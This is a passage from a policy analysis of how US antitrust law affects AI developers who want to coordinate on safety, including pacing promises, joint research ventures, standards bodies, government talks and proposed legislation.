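| Government-run talks | Discussion of risks, and separate promises to the government | Only through contracts, licences or political pressure |
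| CATS Act, if passed | Agreed delays that address the listed risks | Indirectly, since companies could sign a binding contract |
| Law that binds every developer | Any limit that lawmakers choose | Yes, through fines and court orders |
| Published conditional promise | No private agreement, but rivals can respond in public | Only reputation and the threat to resume racing |

**Research ventures.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and, if the partners register their venture, limits damages to the actual harm. The act suits a joint safety laboratory, but Just Security's contributors think it will rarely suit urgent cooperation between researchers, who need to contact one another before they have a formal contract. The act also excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as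 a pacing agreement would.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a review letter on whether it would challenge a plan, and the FTC offers similar opinions. The answer often takes months, and it doesn't stop customers or states from suing. General guidance doesn't stop them either. In 2014 the two agencies issued reassuring guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, but companies remained nervous enough that Congress passed an antitrust exemption the following year. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked for comments on a replacement.

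A standards body could include more developers than a private deal, and one of the Chamber's experts suggested it as an alternative to an exemption. Such a body is well suited to setting common tests, but it should not limit the speed of development, because that would stop companies from exceeding the standard in the way customers care about most.

The government is already running talks in some form. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described secret work on safety measures in August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system for models. If developers need approval to release a model, the government can enforce promises that the companies can't enforce on each other. But official encouragement alone doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. The Justice Department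 sued American carmakers over their joint work on smog even though officials had encouraged it. Hanley and Rao oppose an antitrust exemption and would prefer safety talks with a clear structure.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding rule are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby together for such a rule. A law would also solve the coordination problem, since every developer would know what the others had to do. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that a member of Congress was pressing in August for a committee to take up one candidate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and add language on containing AI systems.

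Until it does, a developer can publish its own promise. It might announce that it will wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research, for as long as evaluators confirm that its main rivals are doing the same. Rivals could then make matching promises without a private meeting, and everyone would know which equilibrium to aim for.

The condition makes the promise useful but also creates legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and it didn't need to show that the rival had accepted. A safety promise is easier to defend than a price offer, especially if the company would have good reason to wait for part of the time anyway. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this risk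 because it has no condition, but it also gives rivals no reason to join.
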